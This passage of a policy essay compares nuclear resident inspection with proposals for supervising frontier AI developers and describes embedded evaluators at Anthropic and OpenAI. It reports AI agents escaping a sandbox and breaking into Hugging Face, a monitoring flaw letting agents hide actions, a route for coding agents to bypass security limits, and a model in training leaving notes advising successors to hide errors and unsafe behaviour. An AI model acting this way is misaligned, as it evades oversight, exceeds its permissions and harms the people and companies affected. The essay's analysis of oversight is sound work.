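The comparison of hours is misleading, though. Crowell points out that the baseline, originally 2,165 hours, rose to almost 2,400 from 2007 to 2012 and then fell. The staff's plan is a cut of nearly half from that peak. The period with far fewer serious findings began in 2015, soon after the years of heaviest inspection. That timing makes it harder to claim that performance improved regardless of inspection, but it doesn't prove that inspection caused the improvement.

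A lack of serious findings is also weak evidence that an inspection is useless. Marzano explains that engineering inspectors look for equipment that is nearing failure, so if they arrive in time they should mostly find faults of low significance. Effective and useless programmes will therefore both produce few serious findings, and the NRC would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as what happened to similar faults that inspectors didn't find.

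The absence of accidents doesn't settle whether the process has worked either. Suppose that each of 95 reactors has a 1 in 20,000 chance of severe fuel damage every year. The fleet would then have about an 89 per cent chance of going 25 years without such an accident. If the risk at every reactor were twice as high, the chance would still be about 79 per cent, so 25 years without an accident would be only weak evidence that the risk was the lower of the two.

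This is why the NRC relies on precursors and shutdowns, which are common enough to count. Their trends support some reduction in inspection but can't show how large it should be, and King concedes that they can't be exactly correlated with the hours needed. The 38 per cent reduction is the sum of many separate judgements about individual procedures. Each may be reasonable, but the staff's own list of drawbacks includes missing hidden faults and taking longer to notice early signs of decline, which are the weaknesses that Davis-Besse exposed.

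The NRC could have changed the process at half of the plants first and compared their shutdowns and equipment failures with those at the other plants for a few years. That would have been a better test of inspection than anything in the past 25 years of data. Instead, it changed the process for the whole fleet, as it had in 2000.

The Commission told its staff to restore inspection if performance declines significantly. Crowell wanted them to explain by the end of 2026 which indicators they would watch and what would count as a sign of harm. The Commission's memorandum includes broader reviews but not that requirement. Without criteria chosen in advance, officials will find it easy to explain away a bad year, especially if restoring inspection hours means taking people off licensing work.

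The cuts may also be hard to reverse, because King expects them to affect staffing in the regional offices. If shutdowns and equipment failures start to rise in 2029, the NRC could formally restore the old inspection hours within weeks but might need years to train enough inspectors to work them.

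## Why station supervisors at AI companies, and who would they be?

Several writers on AI policy want somebody to watch frontier AI developers all year round, from close by, and with a right to see almost anything, roughly as officials watch reactors and large banks. Wills calls this supervision in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Supervision lets public servants get private information from a company without first opening an investigation, and use their own judgement about what to do with it.

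Under Wills's plan, a law would require companies to accept supervision if they wanted to do certain things, such as train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Supervisors would start with regular reports on the company's work, safety measures and test results. They could then request more information, interview staff and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might mostly pass good safety practices from one developer to another, which NRC residents are not allowed to do. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, demand modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

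In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Bennett adds that supervisors should receive information continuously and that the same people should stay with the same company. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants similar access but would give it to outside evaluators instead of officials.

The ROP gives resident inspectors wide access, but its grading procedure and Action Matrix leave them little discretion. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence for giving inspectors access than for giving them discretion. Bank supervisors have plenty of both, and Bennett finds finance the more illuminating comparison.

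### What bank supervisors do

Bennett reports that in 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies, the parent firms of banks. The companies send these teams daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures on their business lines, risk management and internal controls. The staff spend most of their time reading these figures. They also meet everyone from board members to specialists, and ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

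Bank supervision teams mainly judge whether a bank has a sound way of finding and managing its own risks. They examine the underlying data when a question is especially important or they suspect the bank has misled them. Finance workers may not use personal email or messaging apps for business, so that supervisors can retrieve the messages later. At an AI company, a similar team would start with the developer's risk assessments and might then try to repeat a surprising test result.

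Bank examiners already ask about AI. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' AI systems. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* explains that examiners may consider what a system has permission to do, whether anyone can reverse its mistakes, and who is accountable for it. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The framework places no new requirements on banks. An AI supervisor could ask a developer nearly the same questions about the agents it runs internally.

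Examiners also have formal powers. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that they can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it, according to ifeng's *Anthropic Proposes "Bank-Style Supervision"* (2026). The legal status of their everyday advice is less clear. Tarullo (2026), in a paper on bank supervision, notes that the banking agencies have made clear that their guidance isn't legally binding, but haven't properly explained how supervision should interact with formal rules. A bank may well follow advice it could refuse, because it will deal with the same officials again the next month.

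Bank supervision has had mixed results. Hill concedes that supervisors have failed to prevent major bank failures. Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes supports bank-style supervision of AI, but he writes in *AI Companies Need "Close Oversight"*, a column in the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan, that officials have sometimes identified a danger and then not acted effectively. The NRC's failure at Davis-Besse was similar.

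### Testing the reasons against the nuclear record

**Companies can game fixed reports.** Bennett argues that the more predictable a report is, the easier it is for a company to improve the numbers without becoming safer. A supervisor who can ask for anything is harder to prepare for. The ROP's drill indicator gives this some support, but the indicators' omissions were a worse problem. Bennett says he doesn't know what makes gaming worse in some industries, or whether AI shares those features.

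**AI companies are hard to understand from outside.** So are reactors, but a resident inspector can compare the plant with its technical specifications, its risk model and decades of operating history. AI supervisors would have no agreed way to measure a model's safety. Bennett thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules. It makes good rules harder to write, but it also leaves supervisors with little to check their judgement against. They could easily adopt a developer's mistaken assumptions, as the NRC did with the nuclear industry's assumptions about corrosion before Davis-Besse.

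Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, describe a related problem in finance. A bank's old credit scorecard was a short list of factors with documented reasons, and it stayed the same from month to month, so a supervisor could read it. AI models change continuously and behave probabilistically, so a supervisor would probably learn more from how a developer makes and records its decisions than from trying to inspect the model like a scorecard.

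**The best argument for stationing supervisors at AI companies is that danger can arise before a model's release.** Developers concentrate their safety tests around release, but Bennett expects the most serious risks to come earlier, when a company uses its newest model for its own AI research. The model could undermine the safety of its successor or escape the company's control, or somebody could steal it. Leicht adds that the critical moment may be a decision about how to set up a training run.

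Recent serious failures to contain AI agents are evidence for stationing supervisors at AI companies. In August 2026, LawAI co-hosted an event on disclosures of such failures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An evaluator who looked only at finished products would have had no reason to be watching.

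For much the same reason, the NRC keeps watching plants after licensing them, but nuclear faults usually leave more time to respond. A slow leak like the one at Davis-Besse can go on for years. AI agents can do damage within hours, so a weekly meeting or a quarterly review would often come too late. Supervisors would need automatic alerts from the company's logs. Supervisors would probably be most useful before an experiment began, when they could still ask what would happen if the sandbox failed.

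One argument for stationing supervisors at AI companies is that the stakes are high. Bennett assumes that AI risks are at least as large as those in finance and nuclear power. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) calls the scale of the possible harm debated and uncertain. Wills agrees that many of the most serious risks are speculative, but sees this as a reason for supervision, because officials could learn about the technology and set up early warnings now without imposing rigid rules that might turn out to be wrong. That is a good reason to start small, but a weaker reason to give supervisors the power to revoke licences straight away.

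**There are only a few companies.** The United States has 54 nuclear plants, by Bennett's count, and three to six companies at the frontier of AI, so close supervision of each company is practical. But five AI companies are too few to establish a meaningful normal range, whereas the NRC had enough plants to set a threshold that would keep about 95 per cent of them in Green. The number of AI companies could also grow as capabilities get cheaper to reproduce, and a law would need a threshold for which companies it covers. Lawfare compares a minimum amount of computing power, as in the European Union's AI Act, with financial tests for the whole firm.

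### Should oversight centre on developers at all?

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the longer paper behind his post, Wills accepts that giving officials so much discretion is risky. He would use supervision only if the goal outweighed that risk, no other kind of regulation could achieve it, and supervision could. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, put much more weight on other defences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a model's safety depends heavily on how people use it. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from an attempt to steal a password, so spam filters and other protections outside the model have to catch the fraud. They want to strengthen those protections, and they think concentrating control on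 a handful of developers could leave society more fragile because so much would depend on that control never failing.

This argument works well for misuse. A bank's fraud team might see a fraudulent email that a supervisor at OpenAI never would. Under its framework, the OCC already examines how banks use AI, regardless of who built the model. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie replies that some harms come from the systems themselves and that only developers can reduce them. He compares this to road safety law, which covers how people drive and also requires seatbelts in cars.

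The July breach weakens the case for regulating only uses. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it was both user and developer, and a regulator interested only in uses would still have had to go inside the company. But Narayanan and Kapoor have a point about priorities. Hospitals, banks and power grid operators would have to work out their own defences if governments spent all their AI expertise on five companies.

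People who want to regulate at the source must also choose between regulating the model and regulating the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws on frontier AI cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. Leicht similarly reasons that many risks come from how an organisation makes decisions and are hard to divide into separate questions about each product. The ROP likewise covers the company as well as the reactor.

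### A desk or a login?

The US OCC tends to keep staff permanently at the banks it supervises, while British regulators tend not to. Bennett treats this as a practical choice, because supervisors can do almost all of their work remotely. Staff who visit less often hear less gossip, but they also make fewer friends at the bank, so the risk of capture is probably a factor too. The safeguards that Wills recommends, as Bennett lists them, include moving traditional on-site work off the premises.

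Reactor inspectors have to be on site because they need to look at physical equipment, such as valves. An AI supervisor would learn little about a training run from walking around the office, because the useful evidence is in logs, test results, internal messages and risk assessments. The equivalent of a resident inspector's "unfettered access" would be a set of account permissions. The company controls these permissions, and a supervisor may not know that a restricted channel exists.

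Bennett therefore expects AI supervision to look more like financial supervision, with no supervisors permanently on site in most cases. He makes an exception for deep tests that need access to a model's internal workings. He thinks supervisors should run those at the company's offices, so that they don't have to take away a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

A supervisor in the building can also hear concerns that people haven't put in writing. Even in finance, people who don't want to leave a record can talk privately in person. An engineer with a vague worry may mention it over lunch long before writing it down, which is partly why Leicht wants evaluators in the company cafeteria as well as its Slack channels. For the same reason, an AI supervisor would need something like the resident inspector's private office, where managers can't see who comes in.

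If a supervisor had to choose, though, full access to the records would probably be more useful than a desk at the company. A company that offered a badge and an office but only accounts with limited access to its systems would be conceding very little.

### How many people would it take?

The NRC assigns two resident inspectors to a typical site, and regional inspectors add little to that. After the 2026 cuts, the whole baseline inspection program takes roughly 1,163 hours a year at a two-reactor site, including the residents' share. Even if regional staff did all of it, that would be about two-thirds of one person's 1,800-hour working year, not counting travel, preparation, report writing and any extra inspections. A reactor site therefore gets fewer than three full-time inspectors, while a very large bank gets 15 to 20 people from the Federal Reserve alone.

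A plausible arrangement for AI would combine the two models. Each company would have a permanent team as large as the supervisory team at a large bank. If the team had 16 people, six might follow training and internal deployment, four might check security, four might review the company's own tests and risk assessments, and two might handle governance and employees' concerns. Specialists would move between companies, as the NRC's regional inspectors move between plants. Stein and colleagues estimate that testing for a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. At a dozen each, three teams for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would add 36 people.

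| | Staff for each site or company | Sites or companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC inspection of reactors | 2 residents, plus up to 0.65 of a regional post | 54 | up to about 143 |
| Federal Reserve teams at the largest banks, 2014 (Bennett) | 15 to 20 | 8 | 120 to 160 |
| Illustrative AI supervisor | 15 to 20, plus visiting specialists | 5 | 111 to 136 |

If two companies needed the full set of tests at the same time, the AI supervisor would need another 36 specialists, for a total of 147 to 172.

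Stein and colleagues think a public body would need hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States. They scaled the staff of other regulators to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and they warn that the estimate is rough because an industry's size doesn't necessarily determine how much auditing it needs. The two methods give similar enough estimates. A serious AI supervisor would be a small agency by federal standards, and hiring the right few hundred people would be harder than paying them.

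### Officials or outside evaluators?

Leicht doesn't think the US government could do this now. In his view, it lacks the expertise, and its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is caught up in the politics of the Commerce Department. Several agencies are also competing for control of AI policy. If one of them built a team and then lost, the team's knowledge might go to waste, but independent evaluators could work for whichever agency won.

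He also argues that evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, already know the safety staff at the main companies. If government agents joined a Slack channel, he predicts, it would go quiet. And because he is uncomfortable with placing political officials inside private companies, he wants the evaluators to watch and report, while the government would have to make a separate decision each time it wanted to act.

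Stein and colleagues compared nine existing oversight regimes, including aircraft certification, audits of company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They scored each for how severe and uncertain its risks were, how hard it was to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information was. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these scores were high and a few firms dominated the market. Auditors chosen by the company they audit have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be chosen again.

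On that basis, the paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could handle governance reviews, most security audits, and tests that need only an ordinary user's access. The paper covers only nine cases and acknowledges that it describes how industries divide the work without measuring which arrangement works best. The division still makes sense, because a private auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures, while a test that might reveal how to build a weapon needs people with security clearances.

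The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues against relying on private assessors because they would have to build most of their industry from scratch. A government team could be faster, since there are only about five frontier labs.

These positions are closer than they look. One of Stein and colleagues' categories is private auditors whom the government appoints. If officials chose, paid and assigned the evaluators, the government could use METR's expertise straight away without letting companies pick their own examiners. Leicht accepts that officials would have to oversee the evaluators, so the government needs some experts of its own either way. His proposal is a stopgap, and he leaves open whether the evaluators should eventually become part of the state.

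Another option is an industry-funded body under a government supervisor, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Lawfare argues that AI has the same problems that led finance to adopt this model, such as rapid innovation and firms that know far more than their regulators. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* describes a version in which each member company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. It would be strange to give a reactor's owner a seat on the board that supervises the resident inspectors, and it isn't obvious why AI developers should have one.

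### Capture and pay

Bennett concedes that supervision makes capture more likely than fixed rules do. Supervisors have discretion, work closely with the same people for years, and promise to keep what they see confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell when they've become too lenient. He distinguishes capture through material rewards, such as a well-paid job at the company later, from cultural capture, where officials gradually come to see things as the company does.

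Banking hasn't solved this. In 2019 GAO published *Large Bank Supervision*, whose subtitle states that the OCC "could better address risk of regulatory capture". Wills's safeguards include:

- moving supervisors to another company at least every five years
- making them wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised
- examining the same subject at several companies at once
- having other organisations review the supervisors' work
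- appointing someone to argue the opposite case

The OCC limits its senior examiners to five years at one bank, and Hughes would allow only three at an AI company because the technology changes so fast. The NRC, by contrast, now lets residents stay at a plant for ten years. An agency supervising AI companies would have trouble copying either rule exactly. With five companies, a supervisor who moved every three years would have been stationed at all of them within 15 years, and would have been considering them as future employers the whole time.

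Leicht's argument about trust creates the same difficulty. If safety staff talk to METR because they're comfortable with its people, METR's people may be too comfortable with them. Leicht replies that evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill only while access is voluntary, and could be tougher once the government required it. Required access would remove the fear of being thrown out, but evaluators could still be swayed by friendship or hopes of a job, and Leicht admits that the social side of capture is unsolved. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* correctly points out that every scheme faces capture, including the present one, in which companies lobby behind closed doors, but that doesn't justify adding board seats.

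Pay makes the problem worse. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. The NRC has had trouble filling resident posts even though the power companies it competes with pay far less than frontier labs.

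Wills answers that government can offer public service and real decision-making authority. An industry-funded body could also pay market wages. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose paying for students' training in return for a period of service, and trying to make evaluation a career in itself instead of a step towards a job at a lab. Wills's answer only works if the authority is real. A talented researcher might accept a large pay cut to decide whether a dangerous experiment goes ahead, but probably not to write memos that the company can ignore.

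The opposite risk to capture is a supervisor who is too harsh or arbitrary. Wills lists this among the drawbacks, along with companies not knowing what will satisfy their supervisors. Hill warns that constant supervision is expensive and may strengthen large firms that can absorb the cost. The NRC's remedy for arbitrariness was to publish its thresholds and responses. An AI supervisor could do some of the same from the start, for example by being required to write down the reasons for each intervention.

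### Secrets and a growing mandate

Nguyen and colleagues think a supervisor with access to every frontier lab would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, because it would hold information about unreleased models from all the companies at once. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site that is hostile to the whole idea, argues that the US government shouldn't have such secrets at all, given its record on Chinese hacking and staff leaks. The post attacks two professors at the Wharton business school who had proposed bank-style supervision, partly because banks tell supervisors things they could never safely make public.

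Bennett's main precaution is to keep the most sensitive work on the company's premises. That protects the weights reasonably well, since there is no second copy to steal. It protects ideas less well, because a supervisor who understands why one company's training method works will still understand it after moving to a competitor. Reactor owners worry about this much less, so the NRC can rotate its inspectors freely.

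Rotating supervisors and comparing companies both reduce capture, but they also spread companies' secrets. Bank supervisors made more comparisons between banks after the 2008 financial crisis, because teams that each studied one bank had missed dangers that spread between them. An agency supervising AI companies might have to give a few people access to information from several companies and keep everyone else's access narrow, even though this would make it harder for most of the staff to tell whether a company's practices were unusual.

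The remaining objection is that the supervisors' role would keep expanding. Once they are inside the companies, politicians may ask them to deal with privacy, discrimination or jobs as well. Wills worries that this would increase the burden on companies and distract supervisors from the most serious dangers. Bennett would give those other subjects their own regulators, though he admits that this would be difficult.

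Nguyen and colleagues disagree. They doubt the public would trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear, and they want it to have protected funding for work on subjects such as privacy and inequality. Their point about trust is fair, but a team of 16 can't cover everything. The NRC has kept its inspectors to seven cornerstones for a quarter of a century, and residents don't have to assess the price of electricity as well as the safety of the plant.

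## What have the first evaluators placed inside AI companies been allowed to do?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same day that his company would do the same. This was close to Leicht's idea of using evaluators instead of officials, but no law required it, and each company would choose its own evaluators and negotiate their terms.

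The two pledges covered access and publication. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence". By the end of November, Anthropic had come fairly close to its pledge with one evaluator, and OpenAI had signed up four evaluators on much narrower terms.

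### Earlier visits

Outsiders had worked inside both companies before. METR, the non-profit Leicht had in mind, reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI allowed a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August, just after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, sent one researcher each. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but somebody from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the computers they used never left the building. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of their users'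 permissions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

This is good evidence that a few skilled people can find serious faults quickly if they can read the code. It is weaker evidence that the faults are gone. OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't checked. A resident inspector who finds a broken generator is still at the plant when the company repairs it, and can check the repair.

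OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had no right to reveal that it had done so, which meant readers couldn't tell whether anything important was missing.

### The dispute over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

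Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, though it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to it. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions, which would make the summer pilot an exception.

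The companies' worry is reasonable, but it's hard to protect trade secrets without also hiding evidence of danger. Suppose a company discovers a way to make its AI do most of the work of training the next model. A competitor would pay a great deal to know how, and the public would learn from the same facts how quickly the risks are growing.

Attackers can also steal from evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

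On 14 October METR published its own proposal, under which developers would allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to the safety of its models, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions with the public.

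Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers didn't intend. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material, or details of the models' architecture.

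The last exclusion could matter because a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. METR argued in 2025 that developers should keep their models' reasoning readable so that people can check it, but it would need Anthropic's permission to find out why the written reasoning had become less informative. Anthropic's reason is that METR's staff may also work for other companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after an internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR also keeps the six apart from the rest of its staff, and even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

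METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. This should discourage excessive redaction, because the company would have to explain why an evaluator it chose was objecting.

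Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The company is setting up three tiers, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes as follows:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
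- The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may give it more access and freedom afterwards.

Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. A first-tier evaluator doesn't have all four. Trying out an unfamiliar organisation on a small job makes sense, but a favourable report from the first tier is weaker evidence than one from the third, because the company could have blocked the first-tier report if it had been unfavourable.

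Anthropic compares the third tier to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. One difference is that METR's team is less than half the size of the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people can't audit a frontier developer. He thinks they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also trying to design their own tests, and would leave something important unread. Krell is right that they can only sample. Resident inspectors also sample, but they can use a risk model to identify which equipment matters most, while METR will have to work out for itself what to prioritize.

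### Accenture and the question of who pays

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, on 18 September, was the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, including by attacking them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this work, an average of at least $100 million every six months. By comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, for all its work at every company.

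Anthropic pays Accenture directly. When it announced this, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better, as *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it access to their models and free usage, some of which goes toward its own research.

Accenture has a second financial tie, a joint business group it has run with Anthropic since a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

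The letter's signatories also have an interest, because such a rule would keep some large competitors out of their field. They are still right about the incentive. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's evaluation fees, but it would find it harder to publish a damning report about a company whose products it helps to sell.

A non-profit that funds its own work also faces pressure. METR's reputation, and probably some of its donations, depend on companies continuing to give it access. Anthropic is discussing trials with other non-profits that would use their own money, but a government levy on every large developer would work better, because neither the company nor the evaluator could threaten to end the arrangement over money.

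### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November and has signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it calls "embedded assessors". Depending on what each assessment needs, the assessors can receive source code, training data, monitoring systems, documentation and unfinished versions of models, and can talk to the researchers and engineers responsible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of the announcement, along with the assessors' accounts.

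The most detailed terms are Apollo's. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions, and it will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine four claims:

1. Training did not give the models a reason to subvert OpenAI's controls.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it when OpenAI's own staff used them.
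4. If a model did reason its way towards it, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Testing the first claim requires access to the training process. Apollo had already called for such access. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a piece titled "We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments". Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that a model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested, so good behaviour in a final test could be misleading. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who can read the training records may be able to see what was being rewarded when the notes first appeared, instead of having to guess from the finished model.

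Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods that it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports and list the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

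Apollo can publish a claim made by an OpenAI employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for two days during a training run, Apollo could check the logs it is allowed to see. If the logs don't establish this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the claim. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes tips least useful to Apollo when only employees know what happened.

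METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design experiments. It can question saved versions of the model and read transcripts and monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, which would let METR check whether the weaknesses it found in the summer have been fixed.

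ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after the main stage of training. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

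Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment, which seems fair. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public won't learn much from an assessor that reports mainly to the company. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, though it would have to assess a company that recently considered buying it.

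### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the programme because the four organisations are credible and nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them. But he argues that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and he finds that plausible. OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company is retreating from it. He hopes that the pilot will lead to something better.

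Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, gave Boise State Public Radio more specific objections. The assessors' scopes are very narrow, and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

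The rule on approved employees is probably the worst of these restrictions. An employee who is afraid of their manager would have to tell the company before any real conversation with an evaluator, whereas at a nuclear plant the same employee could go to an inspector in private. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell evaluators about their blind spots. OpenAI's approved list may well include the most knowledgeable people, but the company has little reason to include its most disgruntled ones.

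OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and have a way to get official confirmation of what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

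Both sides can be right, because Apollo may see training records that no outsider has seen before and still have much less freedom than an employee. OpenAI's point about the lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but it doesn't explain the restrictions very well. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards a month earlier and let its staff treat METR's team as colleagues.

### Evaluators beside resident inspectors

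| | NRC resident inspector | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The government | A non-profit funded by donations | An outside research organisation |
| Source of access | Federal regulation | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company |
| Scope | The whole plant | About what Anthropic's risk teams see, minus customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Four claims about agreed models and periods |
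| Unannounced checks | Yes, and staff may not warn each other | Some, through its accounts on internal systems | Little room, because the scope is agreed beforehand |
| Contact with staff | Private talks with any worker | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Approved staff, unless OpenAI is involved |
| Publication | Public inspection reports, with most security details withheld | No company veto, narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can describe |
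| Duration | Up to ten years at one plant | Began in October 2026 | Four months |
| Power to trigger consequences | Findings can lead to more inspection, and senior officials can order a shutdown | Publicity | Publicity |

The evaluators have one advantage over NRC inspectors, which is that METR doesn't have to fit what it sees into a definition like the NRC's. It can write that a company's risks are higher than the company believes, even if nobody has broken a rule. That is probably the more useful freedom in a field with few agreed rules.

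Who grants access matters more than the other differences. A nuclear plant's owner can't ask a resident inspector to leave after a critical report, but Anthropic or OpenAI could decline to renew an evaluator's agreement, offer a lower tier of access or invite a friendlier organisation instead. The possibility alone might lead an evaluator to soften a sentence without being asked. Public attention reduces this danger for now, since throwing METR out would look terrible, but it protects evaluators much less than a legal right to access would.

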